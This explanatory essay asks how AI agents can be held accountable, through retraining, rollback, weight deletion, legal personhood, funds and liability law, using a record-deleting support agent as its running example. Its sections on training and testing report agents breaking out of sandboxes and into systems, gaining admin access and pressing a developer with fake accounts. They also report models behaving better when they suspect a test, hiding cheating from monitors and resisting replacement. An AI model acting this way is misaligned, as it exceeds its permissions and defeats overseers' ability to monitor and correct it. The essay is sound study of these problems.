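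Narrower permissions are the easiest measure to check, because the database blocks the deletion whatever the model outputs. New instructions or new weights need many more tests, and the tester has to vary the request because the agent may have learned to avoid the mistake only in requests like the original one. If the agent makes no wrong deletion in 3,000 varied requests, its true error rate on requests of that kind is probably below 1 in 1,000.

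A developer can quickly go back to an earlier version of a model if it has kept one. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. Going back works better when the update introduced the fault than when the fault grew gradually. OpenAI found that cheating had been rising over the training runs behind the July 2026 attack, so a somewhat earlier version would still have cheated, though probably less.

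### What a negative reward does

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. A low score doesn't work the way a fine does, though people often call it a punishment.

Suppose the support agent can either delete a suspected duplicate or ask a person first, and p is the probability that it deletes. A simple version of the adjustment after each deletion is:

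new log-odds = old log-odds + step size × reward × (1 − p)

The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), express the probability p as a number that training can raise or lower without limit. If the agent starts out deleting 80% of the time, the step size is 1 and each deletion earns a reward of −1, then p falls to about 77% after one penalised deletion, 48% after five and 2% after ten. A real model has billions of adjustable numbers instead of one, but the principle is the same.

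In this calculation, the agent doesn't have to fear the penalty or remember it for the next instance to delete less often. Obstacles to deterrence, such as an agent's lack of memory and its indifference to fines, therefore don't apply.

Training can penalise only what the model does during training. Once the agent deletes without asking in only 2% of attempts, there are few mistakes to penalise, so further progress is slow. A fault that appears once in a million attempts may never receive a penalty, and one that appears only in situations missing from the training won't.

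Rewards also reinforce whatever behavior earned them, even if the developer didn't want it. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way into the environment where the original was stored, copied it and received a positive reward. In another task, an agent had to publish a social media post with a particular time on it, but its interface couldn't set the time. The agent gave itself administrator access to the machine, changed the time and was rewarded. OpenAI didn't intend to teach agents to break into systems, but agents that had learned from many such episodes later broke into Hugging Face. Part of correcting them was therefore undoing what earlier training had taught them.

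OpenAI now plans to add a second set of scores that discourage unsafe behaviour. It also plans to define how the seriousness of a problem determines whether staff contain the model at once, fix the problem during training or wait until the next run.

### The case for correction

In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, the blogger Masley thinks that computers are easier to hold accountable than people, contrary to the IBM page. He argues that people who say a computer can't be held accountable usually mean that nobody can punish it socially, but social punishment is only a means to better behaviour or less harm. It often works badly, since many people who suffer it carry on behaving terribly. A developer can record everything a program does, rewire it, and replace it if the rewiring fails. Doing this to people would be more effective than ordinary punishment, but Masley calls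 it deeply evil.

The difference is greatest when there are many copies. Masley imagines a company with 20 million human representatives, a few of whom have given customers dangerous advice. The company could never replace all 20 million with better ones, but a chatbot's developer can do roughly that with an update. He also discusses a self-driving Waymo taxi that ran over a cat in San Francisco. By his estimate, human drivers run over 75 to 150 times as many animals over the same distance, and many drive away before anyone reads the number plate. A Waymo car has the company's name on it, and the company can reprogram the whole fleet.

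Developers can also inspect an agent's past in a way that no employer can inspect a person's. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that when the company searched its transcripts for further break-ins, software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. Anthropic also replayed its models' runs to see how often they would do the same thing again, which no court can do with a burglary.

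Masley is persuasive about the purpose of punishment, and he is right that people tolerate far more from human drivers than from automated ones. His comparison with neurosurgery is weaker. One reader of his post objected that if engineers had written a car's decisions line by line, they could find the faulty line and be confident in the repair. Nobody wrote a language model's decisions that way. Developers train the model towards the behaviour they want, then test whether it has changed enough. This is closer to sending an employee on a course than to operating on their brain, although every copy of the model is retrained at once.

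### Better behaviour, or better recognition of tests

Anthropic's own tests provide some of the best figures in favour of correction. The company put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1%, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Opus 5.5, another recent model, did so in 3.3%.

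A twelvefold fall in a few months is a large improvement, and no prison has achieved a comparable change in its inmates' behavior. But the models differ in many ways, so we can't tell from the figures which change in training was responsible. The improvement also wasn't uniform. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the version in between, was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. An outside tester also saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated a low-severity incident.

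A more serious doubt is that Mythos 5.2 may have behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. It voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a pre-release version considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

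A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic examined this by reading its models' internal activity as well as their words. A judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, Opus 5.5 in 36% and Mythos 5.1 in 35%. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company hardly estimated the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. A model that suspects a test might become more careful, or it might treat the situation as unreal and become more reckless, as Mythos 5 did when it broke into a real company.

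The institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with the internet deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the evaluation explains the improvement.

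One way to separate the two explanations is to vary what the model believes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that tempts models to cheat, and in some runs added a sentence to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 again share one underlying model.

| Model | Cheated without the sentence | Cheated with the sentence |
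|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model, Fable 5.2, cheated about 40% less than the older one when the sentence was absent and 87% less when it was present. A tester whose set-up looked like a test would therefore have seen an improvement about twice as large. Some of the improvement probably carries over to real use, because Fable 5.2 cheated less even without the sentence, though it may have responded to other signs of a test in those runs.

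The results, which peralice calls very tentative, come from a couple of days' work on one task, chosen because it had shown the most telling change. Fable 5.2 did cheat on another task, whose flaws nobody had planted to tempt it. It seemed to lie and overclaim about as often as Opus 5.5.

### How training can teach concealment

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) describes an experiment in which Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model in training when a monitor found signs of misbehaviour in its written reasoning. The model had learned to cheat on coding tasks, for example by making a program exit before the tests could run, and it often wrote openly about its plan to cheat. Under the penalty, it eventually stopped writing about cheating but kept doing it. The researchers recommend against putting strong pressure of this kind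 on a model's written reasoning.

A small example shows why this can happen. Suppose successful cheating earns 1, caught cheating earns −1, and an honest attempt at a hard task earns 0.2 on average. The monitor catches 90% of open cheating but only 20% of concealed cheating. The average rewards are:

open cheating = 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.8

concealed cheating = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6

honest work = 0.2

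Training will make open cheating rarer, but it will favour concealed cheating over honest work. It would favour honest work only if the monitor caught more than 40% of concealed cheating. A developer can't easily tell whether it does, because the cheating it misses doesn't appear in the monitor's figures.

After the July 2026 attack, OpenAI used its models' readable reasoning to trace how cheating had grown over months of training. It found that the models had been highly explicit in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automatic graders. If the company had trained those thoughts away, it might have found much less. OpenAI now intends to monitor reasoning more widely and penalise misaligned behaviour more consistently, but the penalties could undermine the monitoring if the graders also read the reasoning.

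Developers know about this danger but don't always avoid it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic disclosed exposing its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". It also disclosed training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run.

Training may also make a model try to satisfy the grader instead of the people the grader stands in for. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run that included no safety training, and taught each that its grader wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often did what the grader wanted. Such a model would behave well whenever it thought a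 grader was watching, and would do well on most tests.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to judge from companies' alignment benchmarks whether a correction has worked, because training may simply have taught the models to game them. She also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning after the summer's incidents to improve safety.

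In October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect it if the risk were higher.

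The review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, but did neither. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of evaluations may be more common than the company believes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, is less worried by the newer model. He tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk of misalignment remains low, although he thinks such judgments rest largely on "vibes".

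The stakes are much smaller for a support agent, but the mail-order company is even less able to check the developer's work. If the developer says that retraining has stopped the agent from deleting things carelessly, the company would still be wise to keep the cap on deletions. The cap is little trouble to keep, and it works even if the agent has only learned to behave well in tests.

### Orders to destroy a model

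The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to delete models. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, because disgorgement means giving up the proceeds of a wrong. The law firm Mintz (2024) recounts that in 2019 the FTC ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete any algorithms that came "in whole or in part" from data it had illegally collected from Facebook users. Cambridge Analytica was already bankrupt, so the order had less effect than the one in January 2021 against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. Everalbum had used its customers' pictures to develop facial recognition, and the FTC gave it 90 days to destroy every model built with them.

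Gesser, Rubin and Gressel quote a statement welcoming the Everalbum order as a "course correction", because FTC commissioners had previously let companies keep algorithms that got much of their value from ill-gotten data. According to CyberScoop, the FTC had used the remedy in five cases by the time it proposed its order against Ring, Amazon's home security camera company.

Those orders penalized companies for how they had obtained their data. The models themselves may have worked well, and their behavior may have harmed nobody. When an AI support agent deletes customer records, the harm comes from what the agent did, and it isn't obvious that deleting the model is the right remedy. The law paper *Beyond algorithmic disgorgement* examines which harms the remedy suits and describes how regulators and litigants have gradually extended it beyond unlawfully collected data. In December 2023, for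 example, the FTC ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete facial recognition models after its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

The phrase "in part" could also have much larger consequences for a large language model than for Everalbum, which lost one product. A general model may have learned from trillions of words, and an order triggered by a small unlawful portion could destroy something that cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that thousands of businesses use. This may be one reason the FTC is reconsidering such orders. In March 2026 FTC Commissioner Mark Meador said that these deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", and *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that the commission might drop them.

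Deletion can also destroy evidence. In the United States, people who expect a lawsuit generally have to preserve whatever is relevant to it. Suppose the mail-order company sues the developer, claiming that the model was prone to matching names too loosely. The company's experts would want to run the same model on thousands of similar requests to measure how often it makes this mistake. They would need the weights to do that, because the logs only record what the agent did once. A developer that wanted to hide the flaw might delete the weights and give safety as the reason.

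Withdrawal avoids most of this conflict, because a model can't delete anybody's records while its weights are in locked storage. OpenAI locked away the weights of its research model after the July attack, and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve such weights. If a regulator still wants a model destroyed, it could wait until the investigations and lawsuits have ended. Even then, the developer would have to find the backups, and any models derived from it would need separate orders.

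### Why Anthropic keeps the weights of retired models

In November 2025 Anthropic promised that, for at least as long as the company exists, it would keep the weights of every model it had publicly released and of any model it put to significant internal use from then on. The promise concerns ordinary retirement, when a newer model takes over, but it would also cover a model that did harm.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* describes four downsides to retiring a model. Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable, and researchers can still learn from old models. Retirement also poses a safety risk, since models such as Claude Opus 4 have misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. The fourth downside, which the company considers the most speculative, is that models might have morally relevant experiences or preferences that retirement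 might affect.

Anthropic also interviews each model before retiring it and records its preferences, without promising to act on them. In a trial of the process, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users who had grown attached to particular models. Anthropic then published a support page for those users. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

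Keeping the weights costs little, and the research reason alone seems strong enough to justify it. The safety reason is less certain. A model that resists shutdown in order to finish a task gains nothing from being stored, so a promise to keep the weights could help only with a model that cares about its own survival and knows about the promise. The welfare reason is harder still to assess. The essay *Model weight preservation* calls the commitment a good precedent but argues that the case for it as a direct help to models is weaker and more philosophically difficult than it first seems. It is unclear whether a model that is stored but never run again is any better off than a deleted one, but a deleted model could not be restored if the answer turned out to be yes.

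Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* raises the strongest objection to keeping every model's weights. Suppose a model turns out to be dangerously good at building biological weapons or improving itself, and Anthropic has to shut it down. Someone could steal the stored weights, or the model or a related one could smuggle them out. Haggstrom concludes that Anthropic should then break its promise to preserve the weights and delete them.

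He seems right about a model that dangerous, despite the need for evidence. Few models that do harm are nearly that dangerous, though. For those in between, a developer could encrypt the weights and split the key with a court or regulator, so that neither could run the model alone. This would preserve the evidence and allow a later restart, but it wouldn't help if somebody had already copied the weights.

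## Proposals to make the agent itself legally liable

A court needs a named defendant, whereas a developer can retrain or delete a model without deciding who did wrong. If the 6,000 customers whose records the support agent deleted wanted to sue the agent itself, they would have no good choice among the several possible defendants.

The instance that deleted the records has already ended, and a penalty on the weights would also fall on every other business that uses them. Punishing an instance also wouldn't stop its user, who, as Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, can open a new chat and commit the same crime again. The harness and its accounts are closest to what the customers dealt with. A court could freeze the accounts, but the company could connect the same model to a new harness the next day.

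Arbel and colleagues give a harder example, set in 2030. A man lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-weight agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because a defence contractor's network was being used from his house without permission. The open-weight agents no longer exist, and the decision is logged under a copy that nobody recognises.

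One proposal distinguishes two kinds of identity that the law would need. Thin identity links each action to a person or company that can be held responsible for it, much as banks must know who their customers are. Thick identity singles out the agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals, so that a penalty reaches whatever was pursuing those goals.

Arbel and colleagues think thin identity isn't enough, because penalties on people often won't work. The owner may be abroad, dead or broke, and even a careful owner can't foresee everything an agent will do. They compare this to a legal system that could hold only Wal-Mart liable when one of its employees murdered people, even though the employee knows his plans and can choose not to carry them out. The comparison depends on employees wanting to stay out of prison, whatever their job is, and an AI agent would need something comparable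 to lose.

### A company run by AI agents

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. They would let AI agents sort themselves into these companies instead of working out which agents share goals. An A-corp could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. AI agents would run it, but its owners would be people listed in a public register.

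One AI manager would hold a secret cryptographic key and could issue more limited passes to other agents. A pass might let an agent spend up to $100, or read settings without changing them. Any action signed with the key or a valid pass would legally be the A-corp's action, and the A-corp could not argue that a subordinate had exceeded its authority. A bank could check the signature against the register almost instantly, without knowing which model or instance had sent it.

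Suppose the support agent belonged to an A-corp with $80,000, and a court awarded the customers $60,000. The A-corp would have $20,000 left for all its agents' work, including the computing they ran on. The penalty is meant to influence agents by leaving them less money to pursue their goals. Almost any goal takes resources, so an agent can have a reason to protect the A-corp's money without fearing anything or caring about the law.

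The manager would then have a reason to give wide powers only to agents that shared its goals, and to check on the others. Managers would sometimes misjudge which agents to trust, and their A-corps would lose money and eventually shut down. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents with coherent goals, which is what thick identity requires.

The argument is ingenious but untested, and A-corps may harm people before they fail. Arbel and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote that an owner might not let the agents spend the A-corp's assets on the agents' own goals, and could instead take the money out as dividends and close the company. The agents would then have little of their own to lose. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners of successful A-corps might pay the agents a kind of salary to spend on those goals. Few mail-order companies would see a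 reason to do this today. If an agent only pursues its owner's goals, a fine on the owner can already influence it, as in the experiment with printer cartridges.

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, a 2024 paper by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, makes a general case for letting AI systems own property. It considers capable AI systems whose goals conflict with people's. If people can switch off or retrain such a system whenever they like, it gains little by behaving well. Each side may then do better by attacking first, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Rights to own property, make contracts and sue would let the two sides trade, and both would lose future trade if they fought.

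For example, suppose an agent earns $2,000 a month honestly and could gain $10,000 from a fraud that would end its business. Honest trading is more profitable only if the agent expects to continue for more than five months, so an agent whose developer will replace it in three would gain more from the fraud. The argument therefore applies much better to long-lived agents with lasting goals than to the support agent.

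Giving agents property could also help badly behaved ones, since an agent needs money, among other things, to keep running without an operator. Arbel and colleagues reply that a badly behaved agent would seek resources anyway, and that an A-corp at least keeps them where a court can seize them. This is convincing as long as the agent keeps its money in the A-corp, but even an agent that had behaved well for years could move the money out just before doing harm.

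### A fund attached to the agent

A simpler proposal is to set money aside to pay for the harm an agent does, without giving the agent any rights. Leibo and colleagues suggest a "digital peculium", which would require some AI agents to have registered capital or insurance. They take the idea from the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner could let a slave use to do business. If the business went badly, the owner was liable only up to the value of the fund.

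Suppose the mail-order company has to put $50,000 into a fund for its support agent. If the agent causes a loss of $30,000, the fund pays all of it and has $20,000 left. If the loss is $200,000, the fund pays:

$50,000 ÷ $200,000 = 25%

The customers get back a quarter of what they lost and bear the other $150,000 themselves, unless the law lets them claim it from somebody else. The table compares the fund with some alternatives, assuming the agent has caused no earlier losses.

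| Arrangement | Paid on a $30,000 loss | Paid on a $200,000 loss | Who bears the $200,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 fund, with the owner's liability capped at that amount | $30,000 | $50,000 | Owner $50,000, customers $150,000 |
| $50,000 bond, where another firm guarantees payment and can reclaim it from the owner | $30,000 | $50,000 | The same, if the owner can repay the guarantor |
| Insurance up to $250,000, with the owner paying the first $10,000 | $30,000 | $200,000 | Owner $10,000, insurer $190,000 |
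| $50,000 fund, with the owner liable for the rest | $30,000 | $200,000, if the owner has the money | Owner |

A cap can also make the owner less careful. Suppose that having a person approve deletions costs $5,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $200,000 loss from 5% to 1%. This prevents an average of 0.04 × $200,000 = $8,000 in losses a year, more than it costs. But an owner who can lose at most $50,000 saves only 0.04 × $50,000 = $2,000 a year, and so has no financial reason to pay for it.

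The agent's own behaviour may not change, because the support agent doesn't spend the fund and probably doesn't know how much is in it. If the company refills the fund after a claim, the next instance will behave as the last one did. Leibo and colleagues also mention bank accounts that deactivate when they are empty. If the agent couldn't run without money in its account, a large enough claim would stop it, but this would incapacitate the agent rather than deter it. Insurance seems more likely to prevent harm, because an insurer can refuse to cover an agent that has no cap on deletions.

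The Roman comparison has two weaknesses. Enslaved people could sometimes buy their freedom with the *peculium*, which gave them a strong personal reason to look after it, and an AI agent has no equivalent. The cap also applied mainly to business debts. If a slave injured someone or damaged property, the owner generally had to pay for the harm or hand the slave over to the victim. An AI agent's owner would lose almost nothing by handing over a copy. The Roman precedent therefore supports a capped fund for an agent's contracts better than for its accidents.

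### Copies that escape and owners who hide

A sanctioned agent might copy itself and start again under a new identity. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a "phoenix company", whose owners abandon its debts and carry on the same business under another name. Identifiers alone don't solve the problem because the copy can get a new identifier, as Krook points out.

The usual reply is to make new identities expensive. If every registered agent needs a $50,000 deposit, an agent or owner that walks away from a $200,000 claim loses the deposit and needs another $50,000 to start again. That is still only half the cost of paying the claim. Arbel and colleagues point out that a copy that leaves its A-corp also leaves the money behind. They would eventually require agents that act in public to be part of an A-corp, and require businesses to check that they are. They don't think voluntary registration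 would be enough, partly because someone hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with the AI. Like identifiers, these measures would not stop an agent that runs on stolen computing power.

Owners can also use an agent's separate legal identity to avoid liability. In February 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots. Later that year Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued against legal personhood for machines, warning that companies could shift responsibility onto an artificial person that nobody could effectively hold to account. For instance, the mail-order company might put its support agent in a separate company with $1,000 in the bank and tell the customers to sue that company instead.

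This has happened with other artificial persons. The International Tin Council was a legal person separate from the governments that set it up to support the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds, and the British courts held that its creditors could not recover the debts from the member governments. The governments later paid part of the debt in a settlement.

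Arbel and colleagues would give the owners of A-corps limited liability, partly to encourage people to use them. They argue that courts can already make a company's owners pay personally if the company has far too little capital or is a cover for fraud. Owners would also remain liable for wrongs they directed, and anyone who carelessly created a harmful agent could still be sued for that. If these safeguards proved too weak, the law could remove the limit on owners' liability. Bryson and her colleagues' objection is therefore strong against making an agent liable instead of its owner, but much weaker if the owner is liable too. However, a law that holds both liable relies on people having to pay, which removes much of the apparent need to make the agent itself liable.

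### Criminal liability for an agent

All of these proposals are about paying for harm. The law professor Gabriel Hallevy has gone further, arguing since 2010 that AI systems can be guilty of crimes. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) calls him perhaps the best-known defender of the idea. He divides an offence into external elements, such as taking someone's property, and internal ones, such as knowing that it belongs to someone else. If an AI system meets them all, he sees no reason not to convict it. Courts convict corporations, which have no bodies or feelings either, and he thinks there is no substantive legal difference between the two cases.

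Hallevy also translates human punishments into ones for machines. Deletion would replace the death penalty, and a system could do useful work for the public in place of community service. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025), a review of research on the public's wish to punish AI, reports that other scholars have criticised these translations as poorly thought out.

The external elements are sometimes easy to find. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot on the companion app Replika that he planned to kill the Queen, and it replied, "That's very wise." The police later arrested him at Windsor Castle with a crossbow. Krook thinks a person who encouraged Chail like this would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The judge thought the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime but did not rule on whether the chatbot was culpable.

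The internal elements of a crime are harder to establish, because most serious crimes require a guilty mind. Abbott and Sarch discuss three possible answers. A court could attribute a person's state of mind to the AI system, as courts do when they convict a company for what its employees did, but this doesn't help if no person had a guilty mind. Legislators could create offences that require no guilty mind, which already exist for people and companies. Or a court could infer the system's state of mind from its behaviour. If an agent finds one route to a customer's money blocked and keeps trying others until it succeeds, a court could say that it meant to take the money, whether or not it was conscious.

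Abbott and Sarch are mainly concerned with what they call "Hard AI Crimes", where a machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but no identifiable person acted with criminal culpability. They start with a real program, Random Darknet Shopper. Two artists gave it $100 in bitcoin a week to buy things at random from an online black market. A Swiss gallery exhibited its purchases, which included Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. In 2015 the police seized the program and the purchases, but later returned everything except the Ecstasy.

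The Swiss authorities could have prosecuted people in that case. Abbott and Sarch also imagine a program that buys necessities for student rooms and learns from what it reads online. It comes to interpret "necessities" broadly and buys Ecstasy, which its developers could not reasonably have foreseen. If none of the people involved was reckless, it may not be possible to convict anyone.

Supporters of convicting the program argue that a conviction might deter people from developing or using similar programs and might publicly condemn what happened. Neither benefit requires the program to suffer, as retribution would. Krook objects that AI agents, like psychopaths, cannot be punished because they feel no guilt or shame, but deterrence doesn't depend on guilt.

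Abbott and Sarch conclude that the case for punishing AI is coherent but not good enough. Convicting machines would require radical legal changes and might confuse people about what guilt means. Punishment could also harm innocent owners or users of the system, and recognising AI systems as offenders could lead to demands that they have rights.

They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, possibly combined with wider civil liability. One such change, as Ungless and colleagues describe it, would designate a "responsible person" for an AI system, who would be liable for crimes it committed. This would close most of the gap, though it would be harsh on a responsible person who had taken every reasonable precaution. Civil liability seems more suitable in such cases because it can compensate the victim without declaring anyone a criminal.

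### What the public wants

Making the agent itself liable may still leave victims dissatisfied. In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher described a "retribution gap". When people are harmed, they look for someone who deserves to be punished. As machines cause more of the harm, he argued, there will be more cases where the machine isn't a suitable target for punishment and no person behind it did anything bad enough to deserve it. He worried that people might then punish scapegoats or lose confidence in the law.

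The legal scholar Christina Mulligan uses a similar observation to argue for punishing robots directly. As Ungless and colleagues report, she thinks victims can't simply choose to feel satisfied when a developer is punished if a robot seems to have hurt them.

The most direct evidence on what people want comes from two online studies that Gabriel Lima and colleagues published in 2021, with 3,559 participants in total. Participants considered harm done by AI systems and robots in areas such as medicine and war. They held the machines moderately responsible and wanted to punish them, but most were unwilling to let the machines own assets or be independent, which Lima and colleagues regard as preconditions for punishment. Participants thought punishment might reform a machine but doubted that it would deter the machine or give it what it deserved.

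People's survey answers can differ from what they do when they are angry. Ungless and colleagues describe an experiment by Richard Ferdig and Punya Mishra in which a computer program deceived participants and gave them an unfair share of money. Participants were willing to give up part of their own reward if the computer also got less. Afterwards they recognised that money means nothing to a computer.

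Studies of blame are more common than studies of punishment. In experiments, participants usually blame a person more than an AI system for the same act, but they do blame the system. In one study, participants who said a robot knew it would cause harm insisted they meant this literally. Some researchers have treated blame and the wish to punish as the same thing. One study of a self-driving car measured blame partly by asking whether the car should be destroyed.

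This is good evidence that many people feel an urge to punish machines, but weak evidence that they would support putting one on trial. Lima and colleagues' participants mainly wanted the machine to behave better, which is what retraining is for. A company might satisfy many of its customers by paying for their losses and showing them how it had corrected the agent. Nobody seems to have tested this, and these steps would probably not be enough after a death.

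### Legislatures that have ruled out AI personhood

The European Parliament abandoned the idea of electronic persons in 2020, when it resolved that AI systems did not need legal personality. Several American states have gone further and banned legal personality for AI.

| State | Position |
|---|---|
| Idaho | Banned personhood for AI in 2022, the first state to do so |
| North Dakota | Passed a similar law in 2023 |
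| Utah | Ban in force since 1 May 2024 |
| Tennessee | Excluded AI from the legal definition of a "person" in April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | The House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026 |
| Missouri, Ohio, South Carolina, Washington | Bills introduced |

Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies from granting or recognising personhood in AI, animals, plants, land or the weather. Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) lists the last action on the Oklahoma bill as 21 April and does not show it becoming law. Tennessee's law covers algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine", and FastDemocracy records a vote of 93 to 2 in its favour.

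In some states, AI was not the main concern. A Washington legislator introduced that state's bill after voters in the city of Everett gave a river legal rights. The Tennessee House Republican Caucus's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions companies that had appointed robots as chief executives and people who had tried to run chatbots for public office.

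Other sponsors share Bryson's worry about owners. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that the sponsor of the Oklahoma bill wanted to stop companies shifting "accidents onto the AI". The Ohio and Missouri bills would also declare that AI systems are not sentient, but a legislature can keep companies liable without deciding whether they are.

The Regulatory Review's main objection is that none of these laws expires or requires anyone to review the science. It suggests that the Oklahoma bill could have been written to lapse after ten years unless legislators renewed it. That seems sensible, although a legislature can repeal an ordinary law at any time. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, has also challenged Utah's law in court. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) calls the law vague and unconstitutional, and the case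 was still pending in June 2026.

The bans clearly rule out Hallevy's proposal to convict an AI system as a person in its own right. They probably don't prevent a state from requiring a fund or insurance for an agent, because neither makes the agent a person. Their effect on A-corps is less clear, because the legal person would be the company, not the software that runs it. Tennessee already lets people register a kind of company whose members govern it through software, and Arbel and colleagues consider their own proposal a modest step from such laws.

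## Why liability falls on people and organisations, and what it achieves

The 6,000 customers can't sue the support agent, which has no money and no standing in court, but they can sue the companies behind it. The mail-order company chose to deploy the agent and could have prevented most of the loss cheaply.

In the Harvard Gazette, Weinstock compares an agent with a clear owner, such as the chatbot Air Canada ran on its website, to a Pomeranian, because anyone the dog bites knows whom to sue. He compares a harmful agent with no traceable owner to a wolf.

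### The Air Canada case

In 2022 Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's chatbot while booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral. It wrongly told him he could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare after he had travelled. When the airline refused to refund the difference, he went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal, in passages quoted by the law firm Lerners, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had negligently made a misleading statement through its chatbot, and that he had relied on the statement and lost money. Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered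 to compensate a B.C. man*, reports damages of $650.88 (Canadian).

Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the decision an incremental development, since earlier cases involved tools that people had programmed in advance. As a small-claims ruling, it also doesn't bind other courts. But the reasoning should apply at least as well to an agent that deletes records, because the company gave it permission to delete them.

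### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has since ruled out a version of Air Canada's argument by statute. Under AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, cited cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm, according to her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

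The law firm Baker Botts presents the law as following from the IBM page, because if a computer can't be accountable, the people who built, modified or deployed it must be. The firm writes that some developers had already tried the defence, but an analysis for the California Legislature warns only that defendants might try it.

The ban is narrow. It gives victims no new right to sue, and a defendant may still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or show that somebody else was partly at fault. The mail-order company couldn't tell a Californian court that the agent had acted on its own, but it could make the similar argument that nobody would expect a request to close one account to end in 6,000 deletions. Courts will have to decide how to distinguish the two. The company would probably do better to argue that the developer was partly at fault, since the risk of letting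 software delete records without approval is well known.

### What the customers would have to prove

The customers have two possible defendants and several legal routes, and the routes differ in what they have to prove.

| Route | Against the mail-order company | Against the developer |
|---|---|---|
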